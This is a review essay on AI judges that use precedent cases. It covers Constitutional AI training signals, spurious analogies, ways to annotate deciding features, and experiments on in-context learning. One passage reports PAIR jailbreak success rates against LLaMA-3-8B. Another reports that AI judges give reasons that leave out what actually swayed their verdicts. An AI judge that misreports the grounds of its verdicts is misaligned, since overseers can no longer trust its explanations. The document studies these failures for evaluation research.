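# Labelling Precedent Cases with Their Deciding Features and Structuring an AI Judge's Comparisons

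## AI judges, precedent cases and misleading analogies

An AI judge is a language model used to give a verdict, score or preference on a case or on another model's response. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) formally defines it as a function that takes the samples to evaluate and some context, and returns a number, label, ranking, preference or written rationale. The context usually includes instructions and principles. It may also include precedents, which are cases that people have already decided, to guide the judge.

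An AI judge can copy a precedent's verdict for the wrong reason, merely because the new case looks similar. One remedy is to label each precedent with the considerations that decided it. Another is to make the judge list the relevant features of a new case before comparing it with the precedents.

### How a verdict becomes training signal

Many AI judges only evaluate outputs. Of the 49 healthcare articles in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), 37 used the judge to score or compare outputs and only three used its scores in training. The training use matters more for the companies that build large general models.

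The best-known design is Constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic proposed. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes it step by step. People write a list of principles, called the constitution. A model answers potentially harmful requests, a copy of it criticises each answer using a randomly drawn principle, and the model revises its answer. Developers train a new model on the revisions. The new model then writes pairs of responses, a judge picks the one in each pair that better follows a randomly drawn principle, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce responses like those the judge picked. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback because the judge's preferences replace those of human annotators. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January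 2026, it wrote that Claude itself uses the document to rank possible responses, and that these rankings can train later versions of Claude.

The form of the verdict also affects what the trained model learns. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared true/false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 as rewards, and the ratings produced the better model in 10 of 16 matched comparisons. The training method in that experiment rewards each response relative to the others written for the same prompt, so the model learns nothing from a group of responses that all receive "true".

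A model trained on an AI judge's decisions learns the judge's mistakes. For example, if the judge regularly approves comforting falsehoods in hospital settings, the model will write more of them.

### Why judges get cases as well as principles

Principles often don't settle the verdict. He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from Claude's earlier constitution and asked five open models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the share was above 85%. This measure counts a disagreement even when only one of the five judges dissents, and the judges were mid-sized models from 2024 and 2025. Stronger judges may well agree more often, but they could still agree on a reading that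 the rule's drafters never intended.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's public document on how its models should behave, says that deciding what counts as "helpful and safe" remains difficult even for more capable models. Intelligence can often stand in for detailed rules in mathematics, but this decision depends on trade-offs between values, and there is often no single moral answer that everyone accepts. OpenAI therefore adds a small number of worked examples to its principles, usually a compliant and a non-compliant response to a hard prompt near a boundary. It compares the problem to the difference between a written constitution and case law. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) had already proposed a growing body of "AI case law", in which past decisions serve as examples to guide the interpretation of abstract principles.

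There is some experimental support for using cases, but it is limited. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave open models either a long safety code or a short one with illustrative cases, then attacked them with PAIR, an automated method for finding prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Attacks on LLaMA-3-8B succeeded 78% of the time with the long code in its prompt, 72% with the short code and cases, and only 44% with neither, so both kinds of guidance made the model more vulnerable when placed in the prompt. Fine-tuning worked better, reducing the rate to 38% after training on reasoning from the long code and to 30% after training on reasoning from cases. But the versions with cases also had shorter rules, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gain came from the cases. The models were also answering requests themselves,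 which is a different task from judging someone else's answer.

### The nurse and the landlord

A constructed example shows what can go wrong. In the new case, a nurse asks an assistant to word a message telling a family that a patient is comfortable, when he is in pain and wants his family to know. The judge has two precedents to compare with this case in deciding whether it is acceptable for the assistant to write the message.

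- **Precedent A, acceptable.** A nurse asks for gentle wording of true news that a patient has agreed to share with his family.
- **Precedent B, unacceptable.** A landlord asks for a letter telling a tenant that a repair is under way, when nobody has ordered one.

| Feature | New case | Precedent A | Precedent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse makes the request | yes | yes | no |
| The message concerns someone's health | yes | yes | no |
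| Relatives will read it | yes | yes | no |
| The message is true | no | yes | no |
| The person most affected agrees to what it conveys | no | yes | no |
| Verdict | to decide | acceptable | unacceptable |

The bottom two features are the deciding features, which settled the precedents' verdicts. The top three are surface features, properties such as setting, wording or length that should not affect the verdict. The new case matches B on the deciding features, so the right verdict is "unacceptable". A judge that only counted matches would find three with A and two with B and approve the message. In a spurious analogy like this one, the judge applies a precedent's verdict to a new case because the two share surface features, even though their deciding features differ.

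The precedents alone don't rule that answer out. "Nurses may have such messages written", "messages to relatives are fine" and "the message must be true" each fit both verdicts, so the judge has to guess which rule the people who decided the cases had in mind. Five yes-or-no features allow 2⁵ = 32 kinds of case. The two precedents fix the verdict for two of them and leave 30 open, so 2³⁰ different rules, just over a billion, agree with both precedents. Half of those rules make the new case acceptable. Most of the billion rules are absurd and no sensible judge would consider them, but the judge needs something besides the two verdicts to exclude them.

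Models vary a great deal in how well they recognise a true parallel. In *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026), models rated how closely various stories paralleled a given one. A true parallel illustrated the same proverb but could have a different setting and characters, while some of the false candidates resembled the original on the surface. Two small Llama models rated a true parallel above a false one slightly less than half the time, no better than chance. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in about 89% of pairs. Newer models have since overtaken both, so a current judge won't necessarily be misled by every surface resemblance. However, the researchers had asked these models to look for parallels, and a judge told only to give a verdict may look less carefully.

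Judges also learn from features of the examples other than their content, such as how many carry the verdict "yes". *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) kept a set of answers fixed and changed only the four examples shown to an 8-billion-parameter judge. When three of the four had the verdict "yes", the judge accepted 86% of answers on one question set, where human annotators accepted 56.5%. When three had the verdict "no", it accepted 58%. The size of the effect is uncertain because only one set of examples leaned towards "yes", and that set also had a different mix of question types. A smaller comparison using single examples found an effect in the same direction. If most requests from nurses in a precedent file happen to be acceptable, the judge might learn to favour nurses, or it might become more likely to accept requests from anyone.

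### Where the idea comes from

Lawyers have long handled this problem by arguing about which facts of an earlier case mattered. Researchers in AI and law formalised such facts as "factors", each of which favours one side. Ethics has a similar tradition in casuistry, the close study of particular cases, which flourished between the 14th and 17th centuries.

In *Case Repositories* (2023), Feng, Chen and colleagues drew on both traditions for an early proposal to align AI using cases. They collected 33 legal questions that people might ask an AI system, and in six workshops asked 20 legal experts what would change their minds about a suitable answer. For a question from the owner of a mobile game company who wanted a legal strategy, the experts named "key dimensions" such as where the company operates, whether minors play, and what data it collects. GPT-4 then wrote variants of each case along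 a chosen dimension, and members of the public were to rate possible AI responses to them. A finished entry, as Feng and colleagues describe it, consists of a case and a judgement on which responses are appropriate, so a later reader has to work out which features decided the judgement. In *Case Law Grounding* (2023), Chen and Zhang, both from the same team, had people and models select applicable precedents before deciding.

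In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo (2026) makes the theoretical case for this line of work. He imagines two models facing the same new problem. One has the principles of justice and fairness, and can only rely on what those words meant in its training data. The other has decisions that people consider just and fair, and looks for the pattern in them. Caputo argues that if the cases share particular dimensions, the second model might extrapolate along them, and that its behaviour should be easier to predict because its designers chose the cases. He offers this as a hypothesis and reports no experiment.

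Caputo also sets out the main objection to it. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart described a father who takes off his hat in church to show his son how to behave. The boy cannot tell from the act alone which features to copy, such as the use of the left hand or the slowness of the movement. Cass Sunstein, the legal theorist on whom the case-based proposals rely most, concedes that any two things are alike in infinitely many ways, so analogy needs criteria of relevance that it cannot supply. He argues that people build up these criteria at a low level of abstraction, by making their judgements about particular cases cohere, though he later granted that some theory is also necessary. Caputo concludes that case-based alignment in its current form gives no way to tell which dimensions a model will extrapolate on.

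One solution is to supply more cases. If a repository holds near-identical cases that differ only in the user's age, and the verdict changes at adulthood, a model can infer that age mattered. Caputo considers it impractical to cover every combination of features this way. Five yes-or-no features require 32 cases, and twenty require more than a million. Writing down a reason takes far less work. Caputo wants people to deliberate about cases and feed both their decisions and their reasons back into the system. He distrusts letting experts choose the dimensions, because this excludes groups with no members among the experts. That worry applies to any scheme in which someone has to write down why a case was decided as it was.

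### Two remedies and two questions

A precedent annotation is a note attached to a precedent that lists its deciding features and whether each counted for or against. For precedent A, the note might read, "The news is true and the patient agreed to share it. Both count for writing the message." For B, it would record that the letter is false and that the tenant has not agreed to be misled, both of which count against writing it. With these notes, the judge no longer has to guess whether the nurse was a deciding feature of A.

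The other remedy, applied to the new case, is a structured comparison prompt, which instructs the judge to list features and compare cases on them before giving a verdict. This is meant to reveal distinctions, which are differences in features between a precedent and the new case that weaken the precedent's support for the same verdict. Here the false message and the patient's wishes both distinguish the new case from A. Missing these distinctions does the most damage when A is a binding precedent, meaning that the judge must adopt A's verdict once it accepts that A applies.

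Counting wrong verdicts on cases built like the nurse's would test whether either remedy reduces spurious analogies. Separately, the features that the judge states may not be the ones that determine its verdict. A judge might correctly write that the message would deceive the family, even though the word "pain" determined its verdict. Its stated reason would then be plausible but not faithful, because a faithful reason names what actually determined the verdict.

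*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) shows that an AI judge's stated reasons can leave out what influenced its choice. Six judge models chose the better of two responses and gave a brief reason. The researchers attached made-up labels to the responses, such as a date of 1950 for one and 2025 for the other. Swapping the dates changed how often GPT-4o chose the first response by 30 percentage points on factual questions, and Claude 3 Haiku by 71 points on creative writing, yet neither model mentioned the dates in its reasons. Qwen3-235B mentioned dates in 57% of its reasons on the factual questions, and its rate still changed by 32 points. These are older models, and asking for a brief reason makes omissions more likely, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current judges leave out what influenced them.

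The usual check on a judge would not catch this, because it finds only wrong verdicts. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes testing its grading rubrics on responses that people have already labelled compliant or non-compliant, and manually reviewing those where the rubric's verdict differs from the label. To find a right verdict reached for the wrong reason, someone has to change the case so that the patient is truly comfortable and content with the message, keep the rest of the wording the same, and see whether the judge still objects.

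## Writing down what decided each precedent

Highlighting the decisive words is the quickest way to annotate a precedent, but it leaves out the reasoning. *LiTEx* (2025), a scheme for classifying people's explanations, gives one example in which annotators highlighted the same words for different reasons and another in which they highlighted different words for the same reason. In precedent A, a highlight on the patient's agreement could mean that agreement was required or only that it helped, so the annotator has to write down which.

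### Four forms of annotation

| Form | Precedent A (nurse, acceptable) | Precedent B (landlord, unacceptable) |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | "The news is true and the patient agreed to share it. The nurse only wanted help with the tone." | "The tenant would believe in a repair that nobody has ordered." |
| Features for and against | For: the message is true; the patient agrees. Against: none. | For: none. Against: the message is false; the tenant has not agreed to be misled. |
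| Features with weights | True +3, agreement +2. Total +5. | False −3, no agreement −2. Total −5. |
| Contrast note | "Unacceptable if the news were false, or if the patient wanted it kept private." | "Acceptable if the landlord had really ordered the repair." |

Free text takes the annotator only a sentence or two and can express any reason. It rules out fewer interpretations than the other forms because the writer decides what to mention. The text for B leaves out the tenant's agreement, and a judge can't tell whether the annotator thought it irrelevant or forgot it. Writers also include incidental details, such as the remark about the nurse's tone, which might lead a judge to think that nurses deserve some leeway.

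Lists of features for and against a verdict are modelled on the factors used in AI and law. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) uses *s(f)* for the side that a factor *f* favours, either plaintiff or defendant, and represents a case as a pair (*F*, *o*), where *F* is the set of factors present and *o* is the winning side. For the nurse and the landlord, the two sides are "acceptable" and "unacceptable". A list takes longer to write than a sentence because the annotator should also include features that pointed against the verdict.

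Just over a billion rules fitted the bare verdicts on A and B, but listing truth and agreement as the only features that can matter leaves four: the message must be true, the person must agree, both must hold, or either is enough. All four make the nurse's false message unacceptable. They give different verdicts when only one feature is present, for example when the nurse wants to send true news that the patient wants kept private. Truth then counts in favour of sending the message and the lack of agreement counts against it, and the list doesn't settle which matters more. If the annotator missed a deciding feature, the list also misleads the judge by giving it a reason to ignore that feature.

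Weights settle such conflicts, but not always correctly. With the weights in the table, the true but private news scores 3 − 2 = +1 and passes. The annotator may never notice that the weights allow this, because any positive weights give the right result for A and B. If truth and agreement are both necessary, the annotator also has to set the passing score above 1.

Weighting by hand takes a lot of work but is possible on a large scale. For *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, experts wrote and weighted 23,018 criteria for 1,000 cases, and a second person reviewed each set. Those weights measure how much a point matters to a good answer, not which way it pushes a verdict. Weighting may also make little difference. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored medical answers against clinicians' criteria, once with the clinicians' point values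 and once counting every criterion equally. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.993. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) found that, in real evaluation data, no function of the scores on separate criteria could explain much of the variation in people's overall verdicts, a limit that better weights would not fix.

A contrast note is in effect a second, hypothetical precedent, so the annotator has to decide another case for each change. In A's note, the true but private message is unacceptable, which leaves only the rule that requires both features. B's note contradicts that rule because in it a true letter about a repair is acceptable even though nobody asked the tenant. The two messages match on both features but get opposite verdicts, probably because the list lacks a feature, such as whether the message reveals private information. The other three forms would not have exposed this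 gap.

Contrast notes mislead when one change comes with others. The closest existing examples are the case variants that GPT-4 wrote for Feng and colleagues. In three variants of the mobile game case, the advertising providers collected no data, collected it separately, or shared it with the company. But GPT-4 also changed the question from what the legal strategy should include to specifics about privacy law, advertising rules and user consent. If people preferred a different response, either change could be the reason.

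### Fixed and open vocabularies

Annotators can pick features from a fixed list or name them freely. If they name them freely, one annotator may write "the news is true" and another "nobody is deceived", and the judge has to work out that they mean the same thing. A fixed list makes precedents easier to compare, but annotators can't use it to record grounds that its designers didn't foresee.

In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), researchers used a model to annotate 135 everyday dilemmas, but abandoned their first fixed list of features for three reasons. Several dimensions, including reversibility, mostly tracked how severe the dilemma was. Two labels for types of harm hardly varied. The model could also choose only one affected party, even when a dilemma affected several groups. Overlapping features are a particular problem for precedents, because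 a judge that counts both "the message is false" and "the family would be misled" counts the same consideration twice.

One compromise is to collect free text first and sort it later. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a trained annotator sort written explanations into eight categories of reasoning, and a second annotator repeat part of the work. The two annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.83 on one dataset and 0.79 on another, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. The categories were broad, such as reliance on factual knowledge. Sorting moral grounds like consent and privacy may be harder.

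### Who builds the vocabulary

Feng and colleagues started with workshops in which legal experts said, for each question, which of five types of AI response were appropriate, from a refusal to a specific answer with facts, and what this depended on. Every dimension is therefore a factor that could change which type of response is appropriate. Members of the public can rate responses, edit the generated cases, or choose another dimension to vary. Experts still choose the initial dimensions, so the proposal only partly addresses Caputo's worry about excluded groups.

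Language models can easily suggest more features. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, asked models to list what a good analysis of a case should cover, as MoReBench had asked philosophers to do. On 100 cases, the lists from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 83.6% to 89.0% of the content of the philosophers' lists. However, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 captured 81.2%, so the measure barely separates strong models from weak ones.

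Zhu and Lazar also counted the points that models and philosophers each missed, using 100 cases chosen to favour the philosophers. Eleven models produced 5,748 points that the human lists lacked, while 2,542 points appeared only in the human lists. The models' lists are useful for finding candidate features, but an annotator still has to pick out the few that decided the case. Of the philosophers' lists, 44% broke the benchmark's requirement that criteria be general. A feature tied to the details of one case is hard to match with another case.

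A model can also condense many reasons into a short vocabulary. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), a model writes reasons for choices in a domain, groups similar reasons under named dimensions, and scores each option on them. The names can be wrong, and *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) includes a check for this. GPT-5.1 names a feature after seeing the five pairs of responses where that feature is strongest. A smaller model then reads 100 other pairs and picks the response in each that better fits the name. The feature counts as interpretable only if these picks match its values more often than chance would explain.

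### How well discovered features match expert lists

*Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors* (Gray, Savelka and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could find the deciding features in court decisions without starting from a list. The decisions were US opinions on whether police had reasonable suspicion of drug trafficking when they detained a motorist. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B each read the courts' analysis in 50 cases, ten at a time, and proposed rough factors. A person unfamiliar with this area of law read three cases and a set of guidelines, then merged and reworded the factors. The models separately did the same with the same guidelines.

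Few of the discovered factors matched a single factor on the experts' list. The version refined by a person had two one-to-one matches: "refusal to consent to a search", and "smell and odors", which corresponded to the experts' "masking agent". Llama's version had none. Six of its factors matched nothing on the experts' list, and eight expert factors had no counterpart in Llama's. Most discovered factors resembled several expert factors, so the lists often covered the same topics but divided them differently. Gray and colleagues measured similarity by comparing numerical representations of the definitions, a method that can miss legal distinctions between similar phrases.

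They also tested how well each list predicted the courts' decisions. An expert or a model marked the factors present in each case, and two standard statistical methods predicted the outcome from those marks. The table gives both methods' scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| List of factors | Marked by an expert | Marked by Llama 3 70B | Marked by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
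| Written by experts | 0.56 / 0.66 | 0.52 / 0.61 | 0.32 / 0.41 |
| Found by a model, refined by a person | not tested | 0.56 / 0.46 | 0.30 / 0.31 |
| Found and refined by a model | not tested | 0.24 / 0.08 | 0.36 / 0.20 |

Human refinement helped in three of the four comparisons. The test set had only about 35 cases, so small differences mean little. Current models are also much stronger than the ones tested.

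Every discovered list of factors wrongly included the officer's training and experience. Courts mention this often, but it bears on the officer's credibility and can't count against the driver. A model that looks for recurring language will find such features whether or not they decided the case. The non-specialist who refined the list kept this one, so human review only helps if the reviewer knows the field. But Llama also found a plausible factor missing from the experts' list, the use of disguise, in a case about boxes in Christmas wrapping paper.

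Ali, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentation and Judgement Factors*, label each discovered feature with the side it favours. In a dispute over a stolen car, for example, parking it somewhere safe favours the insured person. One prompt generates features, a second checks which side each favours, and a third corrects those that fail the check. In a sample from vehicle insurance disputes, assessors accepted 91% of the features that passed the check at the first attempt, compared with 72% of those found with a version of Gray and colleagues' method. For life insurance, the figures were 86% and 81%. The assessors were members of the research team with computer science backgrounds, and two assessors agreed on only 76% of features. The list of vehicle insurance features has more than 16,000 entries, far too many for an annotator to choose from.

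### Deriving rules from similar cases

An annotation can also state a general rule. Mou and Wu (2026), in *CHAIRO*, derive rules automatically for content moderation, in which a model sorts posts into five harmful categories or marks them harmless. Their method has three stages:

1. A program finds the labelled posts closest in meaning to each training post. Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, explains the post's label by analogy with them, and Mou and Wu fine-tune it on these explanations.
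2. The fine-tuned model invents similar cases for each post. A larger model, QwQ-32B, reads the post and the invented cases and writes a rule based on what they have in common.
3. The larger model combines the rule, the cases and the correct label into a full explanation. Mou and Wu fine-tune the smaller model again on these, so that for a new post it writes a rule, an analogy and its reasoning before the verdict.

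CHAIRO reached an average F1 score of 89.2. F1 combines the share of posts in a category that a system finds with the share of its labels that are right, and 100 is perfect. Training on explanations without rules gave 83.9, and adding rules written from a single post gave 84.7, so rules helped much more when they drew on similar cases. Choosing random posts in the first stage instead of similar ones lowered the score by 2.3 points. On a second dataset, CHAIRO scored 68.0, against 61.6 for ordinary fine-tuning. Three people with moderation experience compared 100 pairs of rules and preferred CHAIRO's to the single-post rules 85% of the time.

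Mou and Wu also gave the rules to a different model, which scored 88.7 with CHAIRO's rules and 75.1 with single-post rules. They take this as evidence that the rules generalise, but their own example suggests that the model may have copied its answers from the rules. The example post claims that discriminating against people with low exam scores isn't discrimination, and the "rule" written for it, that this example indirectly discriminates against a group, is already a verdict on the post.

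Another problem with using this method on precedents is that similar cases also share surface features. Three acceptable requests from nurses may all involve a true message, but they also all come from nurses, and it takes a case with the opposite verdict to separate the two features. The model also invents the similar cases in the second stage, so no person ever decided them.

### Agreeing on the verdict but not the grounds

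People who reach the same verdict often give different reasons for it. Hong and colleagues studied judgments on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. When all four annotators chose the same label, any two of them gave the same category of reason 76% of the time in one dataset and 62% in the other.

A person can also reach the same verdict twice for different reasons. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) had the same annotators judge a statement twice, once against a text and once against an image. They kept their label in 391 of the pairs that the researchers could classify, but gave a different reason in 157 of those (40%). The researchers had picked items on which the pattern of disagreement changed between text and image, so the share is probably lower for ordinary items.

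Legal experts don't necessarily do better. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, gave two human rights lawyers the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The lawyers predicted whether the court would find a violation of each article at issue, and highlighted the facts that supported their prediction. Across 76 case-article pairs, the average kappa between their highlights was only 0.24. This measure is strict because it compares individual words, and one lawyer tended to highlight longer passages.

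Part of the disagreement came from vague questions. Article 6, the right to a fair trial, has many parts, and kappa averaged 0.15 for it, compared with 0.26 for the other articles. An annotation should therefore record exactly which question the verdict answered, because "May the assistant word this message?" and "May the nurse send it?" could have different deciding features.

When annotators disagree, merging their notes creates a new error. If one thinks truth decided A and another thinks agreement did, a merged list suggests that both mattered, which neither believed. Separate notes at least show the judge that the grounds are disputed.

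### Notes written after the verdict

Someone told that A is acceptable will look for reasons to accept it and can usually find one. Xu and colleagues had their lawyers predict the outcome themselves because experts who disagree with a given verdict may explain it in a biased way. Other datasets lack this protection. In e-SNLI, a large collection of explanations that Hong and colleagues also examined, people explained a label that most earlier annotators had chosen.

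The same risk applies to any file of old decisions that someone annotates later. A simple precaution is to hide the original verdict, ask the annotator for their own verdict and its grounds, and keep those grounds only if the verdicts match. Even then, the annotator may have reached the same verdict on different grounds. It's better for the people who decide a case to write down their grounds at the time, although they can rationalise too.

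### Notes written by models

A model can write notes far more cheaply, but they may reflect its own tendencies rather than the reasons behind the original decisions. DeLucia and colleagues examined medical answers that an AI judge and a clinician had both called incomplete, and found that their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases. In one case, the clinician's reason was a missing warning about weights that could fall on the patient's abdomen, while the judge's was missing warnings about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. If the judge had annotated the clinician's verdict, the note would have attributed that verdict to the wrong feature.

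Checking that several models agree doesn't solve this, because they may share the same bias. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI judges and three people rated how comprehensive some legal reasoning was. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the AI judges agreed with each other at 0.41 and the people at 0.09. Yet each AI judge's ratings had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the people's average. Because the people agreed so little, their average is itself an unreliable standard, so the low correlations don't necessarily mean the AI judges were wrong.

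Annotations written by models can also hide a real dispute. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared three examiners with 26 AI judges on essays from the Thai bar exam. Where the grading rules were silent, the examiners split between two coherent readings, and 22 of the AI judges graded in or near the majority's range. If these AI judges wrote the annotations, a later reader might never learn of the minority reading.

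Another automatic method extracts the passages that most influenced a model's prediction. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, tried two such techniques on a classifier that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. A legal expert read the extracts from ten cases and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were sufficient to establish one. One technique's extracts failed both tests in nine of the ten cases, and the other's failed both in seven. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based". Passages that a second lawyer selected from the same cases did far better on sufficiency.

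The technique that failed in seven cases had done well on automatic tests of faithfulness. It scored 0.78, against 0.45 for random passages, on a measure of how much the classifier's confidence falls when the extracts are removed. The classifier's predictions did depend on the extracts, but a lawyer would not decide a case on those grounds. This is evidence against extracting annotations from a classifier, and weaker evidence about the full sentences that a current AI judge would write. It also rests on one expert's opinion of ten cases. Namazov and colleagues attribute this limit to the cost of expert annotation, which ran to thousands of euros.

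## Whether annotated examples change what the judge learns from them

Annotating a precedent is worthwhile only if it changes how the judge decides new cases. Most new cases can't test this, because a judge that has learned the wrong feature still gives the right verdict whenever the wrong and right features lead to the same verdict.

### Correct examples that teach the wrong lesson

In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. One winning entry showed models ten bets, each correctly labelled with whether the person had made the right decision. In all ten, people who took good bets won and people who took bad bets lost. The last question described David, who took a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and won. Such a bet loses $46.70 on average (0.94 × 50 − 0.06 × 5),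 so taking it was the wrong decision.

Small models answered roughly at random. Many larger ones scored well below chance, apparently because they had learned from the examples that people who win have decided well. GPT-4 did well even in 2023, so this test is out of date, but precedents A and B could mislead a judge in the same way. Models can also pick up less meaningful patterns. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) discusses the length of the examples and "copy bias", in which a model copies words from the examples instead of learning the task.

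### The conflict-case test

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, measured which of two features a model learns from its examples. Let *h*₁ and *h*₂ be two features that each assign a verdict of 0 or 1 to any case *x*. In every example shown to the model, the verdict *y* fits both features, so *y* = *h*₁(*x*) = *h*₂(*x*). In every test case the features disagree, so *h*₁(*x*) ≠ *h*₂(*x*). The score for a feature *h* is the share of these conflict cases in which the model's verdict matches it:

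*h*-accuracy = (conflict cases where the verdict equals *h*(*x*)) ÷ (all conflict cases)

With two possible verdicts, the accuracies for *h*₁ and *h*₂ add up to 1. *h*₁ should be 1 in half of the conflict cases and 0 in the other half, so that a model that always gives the same verdict scores 0.5.

Suppose a judge sees eight precedents like A, in which nurses send true messages, and eight like B, in which landlords send false ones. The deciding feature is whether the message is true, and the surface feature is whether a nurse is asking. The 40 conflict cases are 20 nurses with false messages and 20 landlords with true ones. The judge decides each case twice, once after reading bare precedents and once after reading the same precedents with notes. These results are invented:

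| | Follows truth with notes | Follows the requester with notes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Follows truth without notes** | 19 | 3 | 22 |
| **Follows the requester without notes** | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| **Total** | 31 | 9 | 40 |

The *h*-accuracy for truth rises by 22.5 percentage points, from 22/40 (55%) to 31/40 (77.5%). Because the judge decided the same cases both times, the uncertainty depends mainly on the 15 verdicts that changed, 12 for the better and 3 for the worse. The standard error is √(12 + 3 − (12 − 3)²/40) ÷ 40, or about 9 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 40 points. The notes probably helped, but 40 cases are too few to estimate precisely how much. If verdicts changed at the same rate, distinguishing a 7-point difference from chance would take about 290 cases.

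The test includes the landlords to check whether notes about deception simply make the judge stricter with everyone. A stricter judge would reject more of the nurses' false messages, which would look like progress, but it would also reject more of the landlords' true ones.

### Early results with GPT-3

In January 2023, Si and colleagues tested davinci, a version of GPT-3 that had only learned to predict text, and text-davinci-002, a version that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. Each prompt contained 16 examples, and each score was an average across three random sets of examples, tested on 1,200 conflict cases. The models classified reviews as positive or negative, comments as toxic or not, pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other, and questions by whether the answer is yes.

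Each task had a default feature, the one the dataset was made to test, and several alternatives, such as length or punctuation. In one prompt, every positive review was about a film and every negative one about a restaurant, so the labels could have stood for either sentiment or topic.

For the annotated version, the researchers added to each example a fixed sentence naming the intended feature. If the feature was punctuation, they wrote that the review ended with an exclamation mark, so the answer was 1. They also tried three other ways of pointing the model to a feature. The table gives the results for text-davinci-002, with changes in percentage points.

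| Change to the prompt | Accuracy on the default feature | Accuracy on the alternative feature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 30.5% |
| Explanation on every example | +6.9 | +33.8 |
| One instruction naming the feature | +12.2 | +24.2 |
| Labels that hint at the feature, such as "short" and "long" | +7.1 | +24.4 |
| Half the examples replaced by conflict cases | +9.4 | +21.1 |

The two columns aren't directly comparable because the first leaves out the reviews, where the model already followed the default feature almost every time, and the second had more room to rise.

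Explanations were the most effective way to make text-davinci-002 use an alternative feature. They worked better than replacing half the examples with cases that settled the question, which supports the idea that writing down a reason can reduce the need to collect more precedents. For davinci, the replacement cases worked better, at 18.6 points compared with 14.3 for explanations.

A single instruction did better than 16 explanations on the default feature and somewhat worse on the alternatives. If one consideration decides every precedent in a file, stating it once at the top may be enough. Notes have a clearer advantage when different considerations decided different precedents, but Si and colleagues didn't test this.

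Explanations only partly overcame a strong preference in the model. On reviews, text-davinci-002 followed sentiment in 97.3% of conflict cases when the examples had no explanations, and still did so in 51.7% when the explanations named a different feature. A judge that misses the deciding feature in half of such cases is too unreliable to use. On toxic comments, where the model had no strong preference, explanations raised accuracy on the alternative features from 54.1% to 86.5%.

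Explanations helped least with lexical overlap, which is whether every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. Accuracy rose by only 3.1 points for text-davinci-002, and for davinci it fell by 19.5 points to exactly 50%, the score a model would get by giving the same answer every time. Si and colleagues suspect that this feature is hard for models to recognise. When the alternative feature was the kind of text, such as a government document or fiction, explanations raised text-davinci-002's accuracy from 34.1% to 83.9%. Like the kind of text, truth and consent are matters of meaning, so lexical overlap is probably a poor guide to how notes about them would work.

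For all these figures, the models also wrote an explanation of the same form for each new case before answering it. The gains therefore combine the effect of annotating the examples with the effect of making the model pick out a feature of the new case, which is the other remedy.

### Who writes the explanations

*Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations on eight adversarial datasets, which are designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. In seven of them, the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, and in the eighth, whether two sentences mean the same thing. HANS, for example, includes pairs that share almost all their words even though the second sentence doesn't follow from the first.

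Each prompt contained eight examples in one of four versions. The first had no explanations, and the second had explanations written by people. In the third, GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations without guidance. In the fourth, GPT-3.5 wrote them after seeing one human-written explanation for each possible label. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | No explanations | Written by people | Written by GPT-3.5 | Written by GPT-3.5 after human examples |
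|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.3 | 53.5 | 46.4 | 57.1 |
| Zephyr 7B | 59.8 | 59.3 | 58.1 | 65.5 |
| Vicuna 30B | 61.4 | 59.8 | 58.8 | 65.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 60.3 | 57.7 | 48.1 | 63.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.4 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 69.7 |

These averages include two ordinary datasets. On the eight adversarial ones alone, the last method raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 60.4% to 70.4%.

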